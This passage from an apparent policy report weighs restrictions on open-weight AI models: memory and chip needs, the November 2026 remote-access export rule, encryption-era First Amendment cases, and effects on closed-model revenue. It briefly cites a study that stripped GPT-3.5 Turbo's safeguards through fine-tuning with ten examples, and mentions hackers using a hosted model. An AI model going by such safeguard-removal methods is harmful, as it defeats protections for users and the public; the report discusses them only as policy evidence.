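The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one. Developers often train with 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, and users can shrink a model to 4 bits (half a byte), usually with a modest loss of quality. A model with 2 trillion parameters then needs

2 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte.

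| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 2 trillion | 4,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 13 Nvidia H100 chips (80 GB each) or 8 H200 chips (141 GB each) |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 H100 or 10 H200 chips |

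These figures cover only the weights. A model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and eight H200s would have 128 GB left for that. A server with eight such chips costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, renting the server costs about $17,500 a month. Investigators can ask the seller or rental company for its customer records, but there are no records of which laptops are running an 8-billion-parameter model.

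The advantage for the police is smaller than it appears in the table, because a patient user can run the model without AI chips. If the 2-trillion-parameter model is a mixture of experts with 50 billion parameters active per token, the computer reads only 25 GB of weights for each token. A server with enough ordinary memory can read perhaps 400 GB per second, so it could produce at most 16 tokens a second, or about 1.4 million a day. That may be enough for one extortionist, though not for a company with thousands of customers.

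The advantage also fades with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a gaming card match the frontier within about a year. If that continues, a government that relies on the size of the hardware can police a given level of ability for only about a year.

### Whom a ban on business use would reach

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has argued that the US government could stop nearly all companies from using a model. Dario Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," as he wrote in Anthropic's July statement.

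Both can be right because they concern different users. Suppose 10,000 American companies and 50 criminal groups use Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a ban leads 98% of the companies and one of the groups to stop. The ban has removed 98% of the problem if the worry is a hidden backdoor or dependence on China, but 2% if the worry is extortion.

Mollick's claim is persuasive for large models. A bank's purchasing staff, engineers and auditors would all know if it installed eight H200s, and few of them would risk a fine for a model that is only somewhat cheaper than the legal ones. The claim is weaker for models that fit on a laptop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Companies may also unknowingly break a ban by buying software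 from a supplier that runs Kimi.

Amodei's claim is mostly right, but "nothing" is too strong. The hackers behind LameHug reached Alibaba's model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so a ban on hosting would have made them move elsewhere, though it would not have delayed them for long. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei also conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. His opposition is therefore more credible than it would be from somebody with nothing to gain from a ban.

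### Chips and the November 2026 rule

Amodei would rather act at the first point in the table, by keeping powerful chips out of China. This can slow the training of new models by developers whom American law cannot otherwise reach.

The US government has required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign offices since November 2023, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one over the internet. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap.

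According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions."

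An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many can hold 58 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. But they would need nearly a year to train the example model from the discussion of thresholds, which took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming each H100 performs a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The rule therefore hinders developers who want to train large models quickly but hardly affects anyone who wants to run an existing one.

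The rule attaches the duty to the sale of the chip, so it also avoids the unsettled question of whether remote use is itself an export. Its weak point is the word "knowledge," because a Chinese developer could rent through several intermediaries and the exporter might honestly not know who the final customer was. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

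The same rule deleted the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration's diffusion rule had introduced. The US government has thus tightened controls on chips while dropping its only export control specific to weights.

US chip export policy also has gaps. In January, BIS (2026) stopped refusing by default to license sales of H200-class chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case, subject to conditions. Smugglers bring in more chips. Gomes cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before the Justice Department broke it up. At about $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to run several hundred copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model.

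### Releases from other countries

The NTIA noted in 2024 that releases from other countries limit what any one government can achieve. Even a joint American and Chinese rule would leave developers in France or the Gulf free to release models. According to Just Security, export controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check who their customers are, and would do little about misuse at home.

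An international agreement to bar the publication of certain models could start with only the United States and China. Gomes cites Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, so the agreement would cover about nine tenths of the hardware. The remaining tenth is still far more than 760 chips, so the agreement would probably delay a third country from catching up by a few years at most.

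A promise not to publish a model is fairly easy to check, and much easier than a promise not to train one in secret, because everyone can see a published model. But a government could still let a laboratory "leak" its weights and deny involvement.

Amodei says that mandatory testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese Communist Party took part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. Biology seems the best place to begin, since a pandemic would spread to both the United States and China. A treaty on hacking is much less promising because both governments' intelligence services want hacking capabilities.

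Gomes wants an institution with a role similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and chips that can prove how their owners have used them. Large training runs would leave a signed record, and a chip that missed its regular check-in would lose some of its capability. The plan is for the next generation of hardware, and Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use would keep working for years without these features. It also needs a few companies, such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, to cooperate. Gomes would also tie the most capable models to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copies, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download them.

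### Use that moves out of sight

Gomes mainly argues that restrictions can make AI use less safe. If a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, people who want the models will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and private copies, and officials will see less of how the models are used. He points to chip smuggling, the more than two million models on Hugging Face, and free programs such as Ollama, which run compressed models on home computers.

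This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it mostly concerns restrictions on chips and workplace chatbots. Nobody has measured what happens when a government restricts model weights. The effect would depend on which users the restriction covers. For example, 600 companies might use Kimi through American hosts, which can monitor for abuse, while 400 run private copies.

- Under a ban on hosting alone, 200 of the hosted customers might set up private copies while the other 400 switched to a different model. The number of unsupervised users would rise from 400 to 600.
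- Under a ban on all business use, perhaps 30 of the hosted customers would set up secret copies and 40 of the private users would carry on. The number would fall from 400 to 70.

In the second case, all the remaining users are hidden, as Gomes predicts, but there are far fewer of them. They are also the ones who care least about the law, so the harm may fall by much less than the number of users. His argument is therefore strong against a ban on hosting, which removes the supervised option first. It also supports his middle course, in which the government restricts access but pays for monitored hosting, so that most users have no reason to hide, though he prefers to leave the weights open and put the controls in the chips.

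His other objection is that attackers can fine-tune closed models too. He cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which the company can at least police.

### The encryption cases

American developers could also challenge a restriction in court. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The classic example is a law that requires a licence to publish. Courts have never applied this doctrine to model weights, so lawyers on both sides argue from two cases about encryption software.

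Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition. He sued, and a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one in the Ninth Circuit case *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and it rejected the government's argument that code loses protection because it can also control a computer. The panel also found almost no limit on officials' discretion, because they could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.

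In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the larger group never ruled. People who cite *Bernstein* as settled law often leave this out.

The second case, the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), is still good law, but it decided less than the first. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They added that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons, and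 that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licence requirement was valid.

### Whether weights are speech

Programmers write source code for people as well as machines. Weights are closer to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly gave no opinion on object code. Rozenshtein (2024) bases his case against protection on this distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* goes further, arguing that weights almost never express anybody's message, because no human writes them or can read them, and that a safety law restricts them because of what they do.

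The opposing view, in another Lawfare essay, is that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as "pure speech." Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, a test that most restrictions fail. It requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The case against full protection seems stronger, since a person can learn nothing by reading 2.8 trillion numbers, though its supporters overstate it. Researchers publish weights partly so that others can check their results and study how models work, which is a form of scientific communication even if following it requires a computer. The *Bernstein* panel also rejected the objection that a scientist could have made the same point in another way. A court might well apply intermediate scrutiny, the test described in *Junger*, which requires an important government interest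 and a reasonable fit between the restriction and that interest.

Even that test would affect a capability threshold, because *Junger* requires the government to show that the harms are real and that the restriction will reduce them "in a direct and material way." The government would struggle to show this for an American model weaker at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The NTIA's marginal-risk test could thus become a constitutional requirement.

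A foreign developer such as Beijing's Moonshot has no First Amendment rights outside the United States, but Americans have some right to receive information from abroad. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and relied on the data that TikTok collects from Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on Moonshot's own chatbot much better than a ban on private copies of its Kimi models, because those copies send no data to Moonshot.

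### What a licence to publish would need

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still treats a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because including them is a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole system.

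The main requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which the *Bernstein* panel applied to encryption:

1. The government may hold up publication only for a short, fixed period.
2. The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The government must go to court to stop the publication and must prove its case there.

Judges disagree about whether the third requirement applies to every licence. The law must also give officials a definite standard. The encryption rules of the 1990s failed on several of these points. Their 90-day deadline lapsed if officials referred an application to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

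A law could meet these requirements by naming the tests a model must pass, giving the regulator 60 days, and allowing release automatically if the regulator has neither approved the model nor gone to court by then. That deadline may be too short, because a proper study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory may take months, whereas a censor can watch a film in two hours. A delay rule could give testers more time by starting the clock when hosted access begins.

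The government's secret testing framework and its June letter to Anthropic would both be hard to defend under this standard. If officials sent Amazon a similar letter to stop it from publishing weights, and a court treated the weights as speech, the government would probably lose.

The government could also argue that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Under this standard, from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, courts may allow a prior restraint without these safeguards. A model that reliably taught novices to make a pandemic virus might meet the standard, but one that breaks into three simulated networks out of ten would not. In 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, which made the restriction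 pointless.

Laws that require only disclosure may face a separate First Amendment challenge, because the amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes developers describe their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could still win, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The case is on appeal, and its outcome could affect the reports that California's SB 53 requires.

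### Informational materials in sanctions law

The emergency-powers act exempts "information or informational materials" from sanctions, including sanctions that would restrict them only indirectly. The act lists examples, including publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs, and the exemption applies regardless of format. Congress added it in 1988 to protect the trade in ideas with hostile countries.

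No court has decided whether weights qualify. A downloaded file of numbers fits the words "regardless of format," but a court might see a model as a tool rather than as information, as critics of First Amendment protection for weights do. The closest precedent again involves TikTok. In 2020, two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the app, partly because they would have interfered with users' exchange of videos. The Biden administration withdrew the underlying order in 2021, before an appeals court ruled on the issue.

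The Treasury has long interpreted the exemption as covering only material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction. Under that interpretation, an American insurer might be allowed to download Kimi K3.1 Pro from a sanctioned developer, but could not hire the developer to fine-tune a version for insurance claims.

The supply-chain rules rest on the same emergency-powers act, so a ban on installing Kimi under those rules would face the same objection. Congress could avoid that objection by passing the ban as a separate law, as it did for the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek. Opponents would then have to rely on the First Amendment.

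## How a restriction would change the revenue of closed-model companies

A restriction on the best open-weight models could let OpenAI and Anthropic win customers and perhaps raise prices. How much they would gain depends largely on how hard closed-model companies, including Google, compete with one another.

### Why open models are cheap

Only Anthropic and the cloud companies it licenses can sell access to Claude, so Anthropic sets the price, whereas anyone with enough chips can sell access to a model whose weights are published. Suppose a host rents a server with eight H200 chips for $24 an hour and uses it to produce 10 million tokens an hour. Its running cost is $2.40 per million tokens. If it charges $6, a second host can rent the same kind of server, load the same weights and charge $5. Hosts keep undercutting each other until the price is not far above $2.40. They don't have to earn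 back the cost of training, because the developer has already paid it.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares open and closed models on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests on to hundreds of models. DeepSeek-V3 had 16 competing hosts, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In the summer of 2025, the average price per million input tokens, weighted by use, was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

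In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores, so weaker performance does not fully explain their lower price. They also counted 90 hosting companies on OpenRouter in late 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year, and most of these served open models.

A developer can weaken this competition by requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as some Chinese developers now do. If Moonshot charged every host $3 per million tokens, the price in the example could not stay below $5.40 for long.

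### What a closed model can charge

The most a buyer will pay for a closed model is a rival's price plus the extra value the closed model provides. Suppose a law firm wants a contract summarised. The summary is worth $1.00 to the firm if closed model A writes it, $0.97 if closed rival B does, and $0.90 if an open model does. The open model costs $0.05. A's summary is worth $0.10 more than the open model's, so A can charge at most $0.15.

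Suppose the government bans the open model. A's summary is worth $0.03 more than B's, so if B charges $0.30, A can charge up to $0.33. If B charges $0.10, A can charge at most $0.13, the same as before the ban.

| B's price | A's ceiling with the open model | A's ceiling after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.15 | $0.33 |
| $0.10 | $0.13 | $0.13 |

While the open model was available, B could charge at most $0.12, so it could not have sold anything at $0.30. The top row therefore describes a market in which B raises its price after the ban and trusts A not to undercut it. If the two compete on price instead, B's price will fall towards its running cost, and the ban will add little to A's revenue.

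Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, says that a ban would give a small group of American companies "a legally protected moat". A ban would protect them from Chinese and other open competitors, but not from each other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were both closed models. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to o3's performance at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, according to ifeng.

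Evidence also suggests that closed models are not close substitutes for one another. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Claude Sonnet took users mainly from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. Buyers this attached to Claude probably see an open model as an even poorer substitute, so a ban would not change much for them either. The effect on revenue depends most on buyers who would happily use Kimi but see a large difference between Claude and GPT, and nobody has measured how many there are.

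### Prices in 2026

Advertised prices differ greatly. The table gives the price of a million output tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. The prices for Fable 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro come from *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), and the price for Fable 5.1 comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
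| Claude Fable 5 (July) | Closed | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $50 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Open | $10 |
| GLM-5.2 (July) | Open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (July) | Open | $0.87 |

Moonshot's prices are not low by Chinese standards. Its Kimi K3 cost the same as Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet, according to ifeng. Ifeng also reports that Z.ai raised its prices by 67% to 100% when it launched GLM-5 in February.

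Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a lower price per token doesn't always make the job cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output costs a fifth as much per token as Fable 5.1's, but the saving would disappear if Kimi needed five times as many tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 had no clear economic advantage over other frontier models after allowing for its token use and speed. If so, the strongest open models limit closed-model prices less than one would expect from the table, and the cheaper, weaker ones may have a larger effect.

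Many companies now save money by dividing work between models. The coding company Cursor estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost a little over $10,000 using only OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Splitting the job between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, tries GLM-5.2 first and uses Fable 5 only if the task proves too hard, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026). Anthropic keeps Harvey as a customer but loses the easier tasks.

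### How much work goes to open models

From May to September 2025, open models processed about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned about 4% of the revenue. The best open models typically scored about a tenth lower than the best closed models. Nagle and Yue estimated that an open model was used 63% to 88% less than a closed model with similar scores and price.

Buyers may prefer closed models for many reasons. A company may have tuned its prompts to one model, want a supplier it can sue, or distrust a Chinese developer. Some managers wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors. The data don't show how much each reason contributes, so the effect of a ban on revenue is uncertain. If buyers mainly lack knowledge of open models, those models could take much more business as buyers learn about them, and a ban would prevent that. But a ban would save closed-model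 companies few sales if buyers have good reasons to prefer their products.

Chinese open models alone now account for more than half of OpenRouter's usage, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. But at the average prices of summer 2025, open models with 50% of the tokens would earn only 11% of the revenue, since 0.23 / (0.23 + 1.86) = 0.11.

OpenRouter is also an unusual market. It handled just under 1% of paid model use in 2025, attracts programmers who like to switch between models, and does not cover ChatGPT subscriptions or private copies of open models. Demirer and colleagues checked many of their findings against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where more than half of firms used only one model in a given month and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to a single model.

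Surveys and payment records show strong demand for closed models. In November 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make AI decisions at American companies and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of corporate spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023. AllMind rightly treats this figure with caution because Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to the payments company Ramp. But customers have begun to complain about their bills. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

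About half the customers of Hex, a data-analysis company, connected Kimi K3 to their work within two weeks of its launch in July, 金融界 reports. But connecting a model is easy, and the figure does not show how much work they moved to it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Both companies grew very fast in the quarter in which Kimi K3 came out.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
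| Revenue | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue in the second quarter | About $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | About $2.5 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's come from unnamed sources and press reports, combined in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out stock-based pay and charges for donations. With those included, the company lost $567 million. The revenues are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic includes what cloud partners charge for Claude, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

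Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Competition from OpenAI explains this slowdown at least as well as competition from Moonshot's Kimi. OpenAI's growth sped up in the same quarter, helped by what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls "aggressive price cuts". Growth of 144% in a quarter was also very unlikely to continue, regardless of competition.

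If Anthropic could charge 10% more without losing any customers, it would earn another $1.7 billion a quarter, raising its adjusted profit by about two thirds. The same increase would earn OpenAI another $1 billion a quarter, but it would still lose almost $10 billion. OpenAI's costs are 2.09 times its revenue, so it would have to more than double its prices to break even on the same sales. No plausible restriction on open weights would allow that, particularly since about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, few of whom are choosing between ChatGPT and a model they would have to host.

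### Estimates of savings and lost revenue

Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by using open models more. For each week from June to August, they identified closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a higher benchmark score, and calculated the savings if all use of those models had moved to the rival. Total spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%. They applied that percentage to a $35.1 billion estimate of the whole API market, which they based on a Menlo survey. Other assumptions give savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

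The $24.8 billion is money that closed companies kept even though, by these measures, their customers could have used better and cheaper open models. It is not revenue that closed companies lost to open models. The estimate assumes that benchmarks and prices capture everything a buyer cares about, which Nagle and Yue doubt.

Their reverse calculation better approximates the effect of a ban. If open models did not exist and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending would rise by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market in 2025. The increase is small partly because Google and others sell cheap closed models. Much of the extra money might therefore go to Google's Gemini Flash Lite and little to Anthropic.

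There seems to be no published estimate of the revenue that OpenAI or Anthropic loses to open models. As a very rough guide, a loss of 1.0% to 3.5% of their combined third-quarter revenue would be $270 million to $940 million. The true figure could be higher because open models have taken a larger share of OpenRouter since 2025, or lower because much of the companies' revenue comes from subscriptions.

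The reverse calculation also holds the prices of closed models fixed, so it leaves out the price rise in the law-firm example, which could be the larger effect. The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open models do not need to win market share to set the price. A customer who never uses Kimi can still mention it when negotiating with Anthropic. 金融界 reports that Pylon, a customer-service company, received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one supplier this year, and describes such gifts as a way for model companies to keep customers.

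The evidence that open models lower closed companies' prices is suggestive at best. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that each major open release led closed competitors to make measurable price cuts, but closed companies also release models every few weeks, so it is hard to tell which rival caused a cut. The same paper finds that the market's concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. With five serious competitors, closed companies would find it harder to keep prices high after a ban.

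According to Anthropic's filing, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of the quarter's total, though higher usage more than offset this. The filing does not specify how much of the reduction was due to open models. Even if all of it was, the figure would exclude revenue lost from customers who had already left and from price rises that Anthropic never attempted.

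### What would limit the gain

Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 1% price rise cuts use by slightly more than 1%. Their estimate is for one model from one host, and a buyer can switch hosts more easily than give up AI, so total demand probably responds less to price.

Suppose a ban let A more than double its price, from $0.15 to $0.33. With an elasticity of 0.8, A's revenue would rise by about 17%. With an elasticity of 1.1, it would fall by about 8%, although A would also save on computing. Any gain could shrink over several years, as customers have more ways to adjust.

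Cheap open models can also create customers for expensive closed ones. A start-up might send 900 easy tasks a day to an open model at $0.05 each and 100 hard ones to a closed model at $0.50 each, paying the closed company $50 a day. If a ban pushed the easy tasks to a cheap closed model at $0.10 each, closed companies would receive $140 a day. They would still receive more than before unless the start-up cut its use by nearly two thirds. This objection is therefore strongest for start-ups that would never have launched without the open model, and weak for companies that could absorb the higher bill. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that use of both open and closed models rose after DeepSeek released R1. In a fast-growing market, that would probably have happened anyway.

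Customers who pay for reliability and support would add little revenue after a ban, because they already buy closed models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that open models do not replicate the support and integration that keep Anthropic's largest customers. About 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 each over the past year and provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra.

Suppose the law firm also values the support and legal accountability that come with A or B at $0.20 per contract. The open model would then limit A's price to $0.35, but B, at $0.30, already limits it to $0.33, so banning the open model would not let A charge more.

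Anthropic might also struggle to serve extra customers profitably. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If a ban brought it many new customers before its new data centres opened, it would have to buy more of this expensive computing or turn some customers away.

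A capability threshold would reduce the gain further, because it leaves weaker open models legal. Suppose the law bans the open model in the example but allows an older one that costs $0.02 and writes a summary worth $0.80. The most A can charge after the ban is then $0.22, even if B charges $0.30, so A gains $0.07 per contract instead of $0.18. Demirer and colleagues found that most use is well below the frontier, especially for translation and role-play, and a high threshold would hardly affect those markets. But programming customers want models near the frontier, and Anthropic's position is strongest in that market, so a restriction would help Anthropic most there.

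An American restriction would not affect prices abroad. A company in Jakarta could still use Kimi, so Anthropic would face the same competition for its business as before.

Finally, a threshold that covers closed models would cost the incumbents money. Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $184 million a day, can easily afford lawyers and testers, but delays would be expensive. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each month of waiting for approval would cost about $550 million, which is within the rough estimate of what both companies together might gain from a ban each quarter. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had to work closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The incumbents would avoid this cost if the restriction applied only to Chinese models.

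### Other winners and losers

Google could gain more from price-sensitive customers than OpenAI or Anthropic could, because its low-priced closed models are the closest legal substitutes for many open models. If the restriction covered only Chinese models, Amazon and Meta would gain users for their own open-weight models. Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open in October, but Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from it.

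A restriction would probably reduce Nvidia's revenue. Companies that host open models need chips, as do banks that run private copies, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips. Forlini suggests that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. But the loss might be small in the short run, since users of the banned models would still need computing power.

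Companies that specialise in hosting open models, such as Together AI and Fireworks, would suffer most. They cannot sell Claude or GPT without a licence, so a broad ban would remove most of what they offer. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle compares such companies to Red Hat, which built a business on supporting the free Linux operating system. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be much safer, because their clouds sell closed models too.

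The effect on OpenRouter is harder to predict. At average 2025 prices, its 5.5% fee came to about 10 cents per million tokens from closed models and about 1 cent per million from open ones. A ban might therefore raise its income for a while, but customers with only a handful of companies to choose from would have less need for a service that helps them choose.

Start-ups that build on other companies' models would pay more and lose bargaining power. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure" and that everyone in the business would welcome it. The start-ups' customers would share the cost. In the example, an American law firm would pay up to $0.33 for a summary that a competitor in London could still get for $0.15.

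## Revenue as a stated reason and as a suspected motive

A ban on the best open-weight models would probably bring OpenAI and Anthropic some extra revenue, though nobody knows how much. Some people think this is a good reason for a ban, because the revenue would pay for the next generation of models. Others suspect that the companies want a ban for the money and talk about security because it sounds better.

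Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. Comparing sales before and after a ban would show its effect on revenue. Anyone who offers that revenue as a reason for a ban has to show what it would pay for, and that this is worth more than what customers would lose. Evidence of motive would include what the companies told officials in private and whether they also support rules that would cost them money.

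### Dean Ball's argument about investment

The best-known version of the revenue argument comes from Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He posted it on X on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* quotes his claim that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist." He was surprised that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, were so excited about them.

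Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, agrees. He says strong open models cut the profit margins of closed labs, which then have less to spend on future models. Investors also put in less money because they expect lower long-run profits. Ball went further and predicted that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him calling this future "a dystopian hellscape". His reasoning seems to be that if companies cannot earn back the cost of training, only governments will pay for it.

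OpenAI, Ball's employer, would gain if officials acted on this argument, but parts of his post did not serve the company's interests. He praised Kimi K3 and doubted that distillation could explain its performance, five days before Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model. According to *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026), he also wrote that he might be fine with open weights at K3's level of marginal risk, and that he was surprised the Chinese government was fine with them.

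Ball also expected the US government to discourage companies from using Chinese models by warning them and creating "regulatory risk". He said this was a prediction, not advice, and it has held up fairly well so far. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from November, says officials had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

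### When open models would deter investment

Whether Ball is right depends largely on how long a closed lab can charge a high price before an open-weight model catches up. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to spend $6 billion on a model it will sell for a year. It expects to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs until an equally good open model appears, and $200 million a month after that.

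- If the open model appears after six months, the lab earns $7.2 billion and the investment pays.
- If it appears after four months, the lab earns $5.6 billion and would have done better not to train the model.

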